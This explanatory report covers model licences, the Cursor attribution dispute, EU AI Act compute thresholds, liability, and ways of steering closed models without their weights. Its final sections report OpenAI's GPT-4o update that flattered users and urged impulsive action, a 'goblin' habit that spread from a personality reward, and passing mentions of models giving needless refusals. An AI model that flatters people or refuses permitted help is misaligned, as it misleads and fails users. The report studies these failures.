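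Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, adds a condition for large businesses to the MIT licence. The Kimi K2.5 licence, as quoted in *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, requires owners of commercial products with more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display" the model's name on the user interface.

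Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires users to follow Meta's acceptable use policy. A company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out also needs a separate licence. Meta takes that count only once, so the clause doesn't apply to a company that grows past the limit later.

| | MIT or Apache 2.0 | Kimi K2.5 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Changing the weights** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, within Meta's use policy |
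| **Commercial use** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but the largest companies need Meta's permission |
| **Name and credit** | Keep the notices | Keep the notices; large businesses also show "Kimi K2.5" | Show "Built with Llama"; start the names of derived models with "Llama" |
| **Passing on altered weights** | Allowed | Allowed, with the display condition | Allowed, with Meta's licence and notice attached |

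The advice service is far below all these size limits. With Kimi K2.5 it could give its assistant any name, but with Llama 4 it would have to show "Built with Llama" somewhere visible. Meta's developer FAQ also has a section on restrictions on multimodal Llama models in the EU. All the Llama 4 models are multimodal (they accept images as well as text), so a service based in the EU should check that it can get a licence before it collects any preference pairs.

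### Cursor and the missing credit

Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, launched a model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without mentioning Moonshot's Kimi. Heavybit's *The Base Layer Will Be Open* reports that within a day, a developer inspecting traffic from Cursor's service found a model identifier that began "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson estimated that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi in the launch post, according to the blog WhyOps.

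WhyOps estimates that Cursor's revenue is about eight times the licence's threshold. A mention in the launch post would not have met the condition, since the licence requires the name to appear on the product's interface. But the missing name doesn't prove that Cursor broke the licence, because Cursor used the model-hosting company Fireworks, and a commercial agreement made through Fireworks could have replaced the public terms.

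Cursor did a large share of the training, but the licence condition probably still applies because it explicitly covers derivative works. It is also unclear whether copyright protects weights at all, since a training program produces the numbers rather than a person. If it doesn't, Moonshot AI would have to rely on contract law, which may not bind someone who got the weights from a third party and never agreed to the terms.

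### Preference labels from a closed judge

Closed providers don't license their weights, but their terms of service restrict how customers can use the models' output. In 2025, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using that output to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google had similar rules. Providers revise these terms often, so the advice service should save the version in force when it collects its labels.

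When the service asks a closed model which of two housing answers is better, the reply is output, even if it is only the letter "B". If the service trains a reward model on thousands of these replies and then trains its assistant on the reward model's scores, the assistant has learned indirectly from the closed model's output. OpenAI's business terms have included an exception for models that mainly classify or organise data, provided the customer doesn't distribute or sell them. A reward model kept in house might qualify, since it sorts answers into better and worse ones, but the exception doesn't obviously extend to a language model trained on its scores.

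It is also unclear whether an assistant for tenants competes with ChatGPT. The assistant does a much narrower job, but a tenant could ask either one the same question. A provider that objected could close the service's account without going to court, which would be a serious problem if other parts of the service relied on the account.

Using a closed judge only to test finished models looks safer, because no training data comes from its outputs. The service could get training labels from its own staff, from human-labelled data such as HelpSteer3-Preference, or from an open judge with a permissive licence.

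Some open models' licences also restrict the use of their outputs. In the original Llama 3 licence, Meta forbade using the model's output to "improve any other large language model", apart from Llama 3 and its derivatives. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1, but since then anyone who uses Llama output to improve a model and makes that model available has had to start its name with "Llama". Read literally, this requirement could cover an assistant from another model family if it was trained on the scores of a reward model built on Llama. The service should therefore check the licences of both a downloaded reward model and its base model.

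### When a host becomes a provider under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the organisation that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps.

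Under the guidelines, a host that modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

For large language models, the Commission estimates training compute as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. The smaller Apertus 1.0 model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The table compares this with the compute for training that a host might add.

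| Training of an 8-billion-parameter model | FLOP | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 7.2 × 10²³ | 100% |
| Threshold, equal to 5 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²³ | 33.3% |
| Online DPO, 1,152 chip-hours | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 0.28% |
| Preference run on 15 billion tokens | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.1% |
| DPO on 5,000 pairs, three passes | 4.3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.00006% |

The chip-hours are the upper limit for the Apertus team's own online DPO run. The Commission's other formula converts them to FLOP by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed (here 989 trillion operations per second) and the share of that speed used (here 50%). The last row assumes 300 tokens for each question and answer.

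A preference run using 0.1% of the original compute is therefore more than 300 times too small to reach the threshold. The guidelines don't settle whether successive modifications are counted together. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, advises keeping a running total, although the advice service would need 334 such runs to exceed the threshold.

The calculation leaves out the compute used to train a reward model. It is less clear whether rollouts count. For a model with systemic risk, the Commission counts compute used to generate private training data, including discarded samples. For other models, it counts only compute that contributes directly to changing the weights. If a host can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The 0.1% run would use about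 2% of the lower threshold.

If Robinson's estimate is right, Cursor used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as was used to train the base model, which is nine times the Commission's threshold. That would make Cursor a provider under the Commission's test if it offers Composer 2 in the EU, though the amount of compute probably doesn't help Cursor under Kimi's licence.

### The duties of a modifier

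A host above the threshold must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. These duties cover only the modification, so the advice service would have to describe its preference data and training but not the 15 trillion tokens used to train the original model. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

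The duties are heavier if the original model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A modified version above the one-third threshold is presumed to have systemic risk too. Its new provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. A modification can also push a model into this category, because the base model's compute counts towards the total. For example, a base model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and modified with another 7 × 10²⁴ has a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is over the 10²⁵ threshold.

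An organisation that keeps its modified weights private may still have these duties. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market if an organisation uses it internally for processes that are essential to a service for others, or that affect people's rights. When an organisation fine-tunes a model through a provider's interface, the guidelines suggest that who counts as the modifier may depend partly on who controls the weights, so the duties could stay with the provider.

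An organisation that publishes its modified model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the documentation and representative duties, unless the model has systemic risk. It still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. The Commission excludes licences that require extra permission above a certain number of users from this exemption, so Llama 4's licence doesn't qualify. That may help hosts, since Meta then has to supply documentation it could otherwise have withheld.

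### Small modifications and the limits of the test

Compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Online DPO caused most of the smaller Apertus 1.5 model's needless refusals, yet it used less than 0.3% of the compute used to train the 1.0 model. More refusals might not count as a change in capabilities, but a similarly short run could remove the safeguards from a very powerful model and greatly change its systemic risk. The one-third test is only indicative, and the Commission will assess significant changes case by case, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

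Below the threshold, it is unclear who should update the model's documentation. Orrick reads the guidelines as implicitly leaving this to the original provider. It suggests that providers write reporting duties, audit rights and indemnities into their contracts, but warns that an open model could lose its exemption under such terms. Alibaba is unlikely to know that an advice service has retrained one of its models, so probably nobody will document the change.

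Orrick also thinks that a host may become the provider after a small modification if it puts the model on the market under its own name or trademark. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is narrower: modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Thomson could therefore be a provider under Orrick's reading but not under the Commission's, because its 200 billion tokens of further pre-training are probably a small fraction of what Alibaba used. The advice service is naming an assistant rather than releasing a model, so its risk of becoming a provider looks low. None of this guidance is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

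The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, did not change the rule on modification. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, lists 11 changes, none of which concerns that rule. The amendment did change who supervises AI systems. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission's AI Office generally supervises a system when the same group of companies made both the system and its underlying model. National authorities would normally supervise an assistant that the advice service built on another company's model.

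Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has so far relied mostly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail.

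### Who answers for a wrong answer

A host below the threshold can still be liable for what its assistant tells people. The Commission's guidelines explicitly don't cover liability, which depends on other laws, such as those on negligence and consumer protection.

The host is unlikely to recover much from the original developer. Moonshot AI (2025) keeps the MIT licence's standard disclaimer for Kimi K2, supplying the model "as is" and rejecting liability for claims arising from its use. A tenant who missed a deadline because of the assistant never agreed to that disclaimer, but the obvious party for her to claim against is the advice service, which chose the model, retrained it and offered it to her.

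A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and awarded the customer damages for negligent misrepresentation. Using a closed model wouldn't necessarily have protected the airline, because the customer relied on the airline's website.

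Retraining may matter more under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, software is a product, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available is treated as a manufacturer. Preference training that changes when an assistant gives safety warnings might well count as a substantial modification, however little compute it used. The directive covers injury and damage to property but not purely financial loss, so the tenant with the missed deadline would need another legal route.

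A host therefore has good reason to keep its training data, its test results and a record of which version ran on which day. These would help it find out what went wrong and show that it had taken reasonable care.

### Keeping a version when later ones close

A provider can retire a hosted model, but an organisation that has downloaded an open model can usually keep using that version under its original licence. Under its terms, the Apache 2.0 copyright licence is perpetual and irrevocable, and the MIT licence has no end date. The Llama licence is less secure because Meta can end it if a user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model.

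The next version of a model may come on worse terms. Under the licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, a business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million over 12 months (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). K2.5's threshold was $20 million a month, and a business that crossed it only had to display a name. The new clause wouldn't apply to the advice service, but it could apply to a company that runs the model for the service.

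Later versions may also be closed. Heavybit, which invests in software companies, reported in spring 2026 that Meta had planned to move to closed models before partly reversing course. It expected most Chinese developers to close their best models eventually, but it offered little evidence for this and noted that Nvidia had committed $26 billion to open models. The advice service should store its own copy of the weights, the tokenizer and the licence text, because the download page may be taken down.

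## Steering a model from outside: what text or token probabilities allow

Customers of a closed hosted model cannot store or retrain its weights, but they can still use a reward model to choose among its answers, to shift individual token probabilities where the provider reveals them, or to train a second model that works alongside it.

### Why the main training methods need the weights

Reinforcement learning multiplies the gradient of each sampled answer's log-probability by that answer's advantage. The gradient has one number for every weight, giving the effect of a tiny increase in that weight on the log-probability. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs 8 billion numbers, which are computed by working backwards through the whole network. DPO and supervised fine-tuning use different multipliers but need the same gradient.

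An interface that returns only text or token probabilities doesn't supply this gradient. A customer may learn that the model opens its answer with "Yes" 80% of the time, but not which of its billions of weights to change to make that 40%. Finding out by nudging each weight and measuring the result would require write access. Even a customer who knew the right change couldn't apply it, because requests go to the provider's copy of the model, which only the provider can alter. Providers that offer fine-tuning sell this as a service.

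| Method | Access needed | Where the change is stored |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO, PPO | Weights and gradients | The model's weights |
| Adding signals to the model's internal computations | Internal values, during generation | Nowhere, or in a separate value model |
| Guided decoding, proxy tuning, token reweighting | Token probabilities, and control over the next token | A second model |
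| Best-of-n | Text alone | Nowhere |
| Prompt improvement | Text alone | The prompt |
| Advisor model, answer rewriting | Text alone | A second model |

### Best-of-n

The simplest way to use a reward model with text alone is to ask the same question several times and keep the answer with the highest score. The customer pays for every answer, including those discarded. If each answer has a 0.1 probability of being the wanted kind, the probability that 16 samples include at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%.

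| Samples | Included, if 10% of answers are of the wanted kind | If 1% are | If 0.1% are | Limit on KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 4 | 34% | 4% | 0.4% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 81% | 15% | 1.6% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% | 6% | 3.17 |

The last column limits how far best-of-n can move the answers from the model's original distribution, measured in nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The formula is

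> KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranking all the model's possible answers by score, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), assuming no ties. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank u. The best of n has rank u with density n × uⁿ⁻¹, so the KL divergence is the average of ln n + (n − 1) ln u over the winning answers. The average of ln u for these answers is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

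Many researchers, including Gao and colleagues, treated this as an exact value. Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* that it is an upper bound under fairly general conditions, and exact only if every answer has its own score and the scores vary continuously. Ties make the shift smaller. If the reward model gives one score to the wanted 10% of answers and a lower one to the rest, best-of-16 has a KL of 1.42, not 1.84.

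Best-of-n is also close to what training with a KL penalty would achieve. In the earlier example, the three answers to the housing question had original probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. For that example, the table compares best-of-4 with the policy that has the highest expected reward at the same KL.

| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
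| Best of 4 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.21 | 0.52 |
| Optimal training (β about 0.76) | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 1.26 | 0.52 |

Best-of-4 gets 94% of the possible gain here. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that best-of-n and reinforcement learning with a KL limit become equivalent as answers get longer, if n is the exponential of that limit. Their proof assumes that each token is independent of the earlier ones and that the reward adds up token by token. Neither assumption is true of real language models, but the result helps to explain why best-of-n often does as well as reinforcement learning in experiments.

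The returns diminish quickly, though. Mroueh shows that if the original scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, no method can raise the average score by more than √(2 × KL) standard deviations. For best-of-16 that limit is 1.92, and with normally distributed scores the best of 16 averages 1.77. Using 256 samples, 16 times as many, raises the average only to about 2.8. These gains are in the reward model's score, and real quality may improve less or even fall, as Gao and colleagues found.

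Best-of-n also needs samples that differ from each other. A host can make its model's answers more varied by raising the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to omit temperature from their requests unless they switch off the model's reasoning, and they can't switch it off in GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the guide. If the advice service used Astra and got 16 nearly identical answers, it would have to vary the prompt instead.

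### Guided decoding

Guided decoding applies the reward earlier, while the model is still writing. At each step it multiplies the probability of every possible next token by an estimate of how well answers that continue with that token turn out:

> new probability of a token = old probability × V(token) / total

V is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the model might finish the answer after that token. Suppose the model opens its answer to the housing question with "Yes" 80% of the time and "Often" 20%, and that V is 1.5 for "Yes" and 6 for "Often". Multiplying each probability by its V gives 1.2 in both cases, so each opening now has a 50% chance. If V were exact, choosing every token this way would produce the same distribution as perfect training with a KL penalty, without changing any weights.

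In practice, a second model has to estimate V, usually a value model trained on unfinished answers. A reward model trained on complete answers may give an inaccurate score to a fragment such as "Often, but it can".

The method also needs the probabilities of the plausible next tokens and control over which one the model continues from. A host has both, but a customer would have to send a separate request for each token (100 requests for a 100-token answer), and the interface would have to let the customer continue a partly written answer.

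Proxy tuning gets its multiplier from a small model and its tuned version. It adds the difference between their logits (the raw scores behind token probabilities) to the large model's logits, as described in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026). If tuning doubled the small model's probability of saying "Often", proxy tuning doubles the large model's probability of saying it, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The advice service could train a small downloaded model on its reward model's scores and use proxy tuning to apply the resulting change to a larger model. It would still need the large model's output probabilities, and the models would have to split text into the same tokens.

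Some methods need even deeper access. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, add random noise to the pre-logits, the internal values from which the last layer computes its logits. They generate a batch of answers with different noise, score them, average the noise with more weight on the high-scoring answers, and start the next batch from that average. This raised the reward faster than best-of-n for the same number of samples. It also beat RE-Control, an earlier method whose developers used 349,000 prompts to collect data for its value model. The method could suit a host that wants to avoid training, but a customer who receives only text or token probabilities can't add this noise.

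### Learning from examples with token probabilities alone

*Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that providers should reveal token probabilities so that customers can adapt closed models. Its method, Plugin, uses a small reweighting model that outputs a probability for every token. Plugin multiplies these probabilities by the closed model's and rescales the results to add up to 1. Training adjusts only the small model, until the combination gives high probability to a set of example texts.

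They tried this on four writing tasks. The scores below are ROUGE-L scores for Llama 3.1 8B, out of 100, which measure how much of the wording matches a reference text in the same order.

| Task | Plain prompt | Three examples in the prompt | Small model alone | Plugin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting data into words (E2E NLG) | 50.0 | 51.3 | 41.0 | 52.5 |
| Putting facts into words (Web NLG) | 39.8 | 46.5 | 28.8 | 48.7 |
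| Writing a sentence from given words (CommonGen) | 24.9 | 31.2 | 34.0 | 50.4 |
| Adidas product descriptions | 14.9 | 14.1 | 17.5 | 17.6 |

Plugin came first on all four, but its lead over a prompt with three examples was large only on CommonGen. On the Adidas descriptions, the small model alone did just as well by this measure. Three human evaluators saw a clearer difference. They compared outputs for 100 products and picked Plugin's over the three-example prompt's 81% of the time, but they were asked to choose the text closest to the reference, not the better description. Plugin also used 25.6% of the 50 words most typical of Adidas's own texts, while the unaided model used 13.8%.

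Hiranandani and colleagues tested Plugin on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download. They treated these models as closed because commercial models didn't offer the access they needed. Plugin learned from example texts rather than from a reward. A customer holds the reweighting model's weights and could probably train it on a reward model's scores, but these experiments didn't test that. The researchers expect the method to struggle with complex reasoning, because it changes the choice of tokens but not the large model's internal processing.

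### Which closed models still return token probabilities

Access to token probabilities has become rarer for the strongest models. The table shows what access was available for several OpenAI and Google models in the second half of 2026.

| Models | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes |
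| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | No |

Google introduced token probabilities on its Vertex AI platform only in July 2025, when *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to build more reliable applications. A developer later reported on Google's developer forum, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that requests for token probabilities from two Gemini 3 models had worked until that day and now produced an error. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug, and the reply was that it was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return token probabilities.

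Even supported access can be unreliable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers found that GPT-5.2 returned the probability of the token it had chosen, but requests for two or more alternatives caused a server error. Guided decoding needs those alternatives. One developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still got errors from GPT-5.4 mini. An advice service that built its assistant on token probabilities would have to give up the strongest models and rely on a feature that its provider might break or withdraw.

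### Improving the prompt with a reward

Best-of-n treats each question separately, so a high score for one answer doesn't improve later answers. Other methods accumulate the effect of rewards using only text, which is a serious objection to the claim that rewards can't steer a closed model.

One method, *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), improves the prompt. It starts with a short prompt and tries it on a few training questions. A language model then receives the prompt, the attempts, their scores and any written feedback, such as an error message, and proposes a revised one. If the new prompt scores higher on the same questions, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool.

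GEPA keeps every prompt that scores best on at least one question, then drops any that another prompt matches or beats on every question. It picks the next prompt to improve at random from those left, favouring prompts that lead on many questions. Always picking the prompt with the best average tends to get stuck, and in a comparison on four tasks it gave about half the improvement of GEPA's method.

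The finished prompts can be long and specific. One system answers questions by searching twice, and its original prompt was a single line asking for a search query. GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 mini explains that the second search should look for what the first one missed. For instance, if the question is about a wider region and the first search found the population of a small parish, the second should look up the region.

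Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B, an open model, so that they could use both.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several searches (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Checking claims against several documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Protecting private data when using an outside model (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
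| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of six tasks with about 3,900 rollouts on average, compared with GRPO's 24,000. On GPT-4.1 mini, a closed model that GRPO can't train from outside, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2.

More than 90% of GEPA's total lead over GRPO comes from the first two tasks, where a written rule about what to search for can fix many failures at once. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, where results are harder to improve by giving advice. The GRPO runs were also fairly short. Agrawal and colleagues say that other researchers use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. The GRPO training mainly updated a small set of added weights (LoRA), though training all the weights gave a similar result.

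For the advice service, the score could come from its reward model, and the written feedback from the reasons staff give for preferring one answer to another. GEPA can use these reasons directly. A faulty reward model could skew GEPA's results just as it skews those of reinforcement learning, but staff would find the fault much more easily. If the reward model overrates referrals, the new prompt might contain the sentence "always offer an adviser", which anyone can read and delete.

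### Training a small model to advise or correct the large one

*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small open model to write advice for each question, instead of using one prompt for all of them. The closed model receives the question and the advice and writes an answer, which a program scores. GRPO then updates the small model to make advice that led to high scores more probable.

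A customer can train a small model with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the closed model as part of the scoring step. The update doesn't need the gradient of the score, so the customer needs access to the weights of only the small model.

On a tax-calculation test, GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8% on its own, 58.4% with a GEPA prompt and 76.8% with a trained advisor model. Asawa and colleagues then paired the same advisor, without further training, with GPT-5.2, whose score rose from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test had only 25 questions, so the sizes of these gains are uncertain. Bad advice can also reduce accuracy, as an untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score to 52.0%.

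Their experiments on personal preferences are closer to the advice service's needs. Five imaginary users each wanted reviews of a particular length, between 10 and 1,000 words, and the advisor model had to discover the lengths from the scores alone. It earned 0.94 out of 1 with GPT-4o mini, while GEPA barely improved on the plain prompt. The advisor model even beat a prompt that stated every user's preference. However, the researchers had told it to consider length. Without that hint, it reached the same score but needed up to four times as much training.

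To measure how much a customer loses by training an advisor model instead of the large model itself, Asawa and colleagues tested both approaches with open models on translation from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers. Qwen2.5 7B scored 31.2 alone, 39.0 with a 3-billion-parameter advisor model and 42.4 after direct reinforcement learning, so the advisor achieved about 70% of the gain from direct training. It brought no significant gain on standard mathematics problems, where it had no useful advice to give.

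A small model can also rewrite the closed model's answer. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) train one on preferred and rejected answers so that it learns to turn rejected answers into preferred ones. They used the same trained Aligner to improve the outputs of 11 language models, and it can work on models available only through a programming interface. The advice service could collect training data as Thomson Reuters did, by having staff correct drafts. Its Aligner might then turn "Yes, you have to pay back overpaid housing benefit" into "Often, but it can depend on who made the mistake".

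The service would hold the Aligner's weights and could train them further with its own reward model. But this small model would write the final answer, and it might introduce a mistake about benefit rules that the large model had avoided. An advisor model reduces this risk because the large model still writes the final answer and may not follow poor advice.

### What the customer still gives up

These experiments show that rewards can change what users receive from a system built on a closed model. But the model's own probabilities for any given text stay the same, so the customer has to apply the steering again for every answer.

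Sampling many answers per question can get expensive. A GRPO run with 24,000 rollouts generates as many answers as best-of-16 does for 1,500 questions, after which the trained model needs only one answer per question. (Training also computes gradients, so this comparison somewhat understates the computation it needs.) A better prompt is much cheaper because it only adds some input to each request. An advisor model adds a call to a small model, and one version also has the closed model write a first attempt, which doubles the number of answers the customer buys. Asawa and colleagues calculate that training an advisor on 200 questions, with 20 passes and 8 samples per question in each pass, would take 32,000 calls to the closed model and cost thousands of dollars for a leading one, so they trained with cheaper models.

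A better prompt makes sampling several answers more effective. If it raises the share of good answers from 10% to 50%, four samples include a good one 94% of the time, more often than 16 samples with the old prompt would. For an advice service, combining the two methods is probably the best way to use a reward model with a closed system.

The second limit is that best-of-n can only select from answers the closed model already produces. If only one answer in a thousand is of the wanted kind, 16 samples include one 1.6% of the time, and this chance doesn't improve with use. Reinforcement learning also struggles with rare answers, but each success makes the next one more likely. Prompts and advice can do more than best-of-n because they can supply missing facts, such as a phone number, but they still depend on the closed model following them. The provider's training determines how closely it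 does so, and a customer can't change that if, for example, the model keeps refusing to discuss evictions.

The customer also has no control over later versions. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page lists 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5 and o3, so customers will have to move anything they have fitted to those models to another one. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 includes ready-made prompts for habits such as overusing lists and stopping to ask questions, but it says these address behaviour seen in Astra and advises customers to test them on their own model.

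Switching to a new model may not require starting again. Prompts that GEPA had developed on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the gain from prompts developed on GPT-4.1 mini itself. Advisor models trained with GPT-4o mini also worked with GPT-5, though they matched users' preferred lengths less closely. The reward model can score a new model's answers without being changed, but staff should first check its accuracy on those answers.

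## What providers of closed models report and let customers train

A customer who steers a closed model builds on the provider's training, which used rewards that the customer can't see or change. OpenAI has publicly explained how two of its rewards went wrong. It has also sold customers a limited form of reward-based training, which it is now withdrawing.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

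On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training behind such updates. After supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once, covering matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

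Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a tenant says she will stop paying rent until her landlord fixes the boiler. The primary signal scores a warning about eviction 0.4 higher than an encouraging reply, but two new signals each score the encouraging reply 0.6 higher. Each new signal takes a quarter of the total weight from the primary one. Before training, the model gives each reply half the time, and training reaches the optimum with β at 0.1.

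| Signals in the reward | Warning's lead in reward | Share of warnings after training |
|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 0.40 | 98% |
| Primary and one new signal | 0.15 | 82% |
| Primary and both new signals | −0.10 | 27% |

Someone who tested each new signal alone would find that the model still usually gave the warning. OpenAI hasn't published how it actually weighted its signals, so outsiders can't tell how closely its case resembled this example.

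The update's results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the launch. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, and the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update because of the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision.

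The A/B test had a more basic weakness, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for earning good ones. A good result might therefore mean only that the training had worked as designed. Ziegler and colleagues warned of the same circularity in their own tests. It would help an advice service to keep at least one measure out of its reward, such as whether clients met their deadlines.

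By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to block a launch over doubts about a model's behaviour even when the measurements look good.

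### Goblins from a reward for nerdiness

The second fault was much less serious but took longer to trace. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The use of these words grew with later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it mainly to "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select.

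Nerdy answers made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as common per response in Nerdy answers as in the others. Part of the difference came from the Nerdy system prompt, which asked for playful language. To find the rest, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out for favouring the answers with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

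OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. For example, if training tripled the rate in Nerdy answers from 10 to 30 per thousand, it might also triple the rate in ordinary answers from 1 to 3 per ten thousand.

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others. The formula for the optimal policy doesn't predict this, because it treats every prompt separately and leaves the answers unchanged where no reward applies.

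A habit can spread further when developers use one model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning of the next, as they often do. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. An advice service that trains each new assistant on the old one's best answers could pass on its habits in the same way.

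OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to the model's Codex prompt to suppress these mentions.

### What customers could do about it

During the GPT-4o incident, ChatGPT users could write custom instructions asking for less flattery, as OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* pointed out, but they couldn't restore the earlier version themselves. Businesses using GPT-4o through the API were better protected if they had specified a dated version, such as the one from November 2024, because the update was to ChatGPT.

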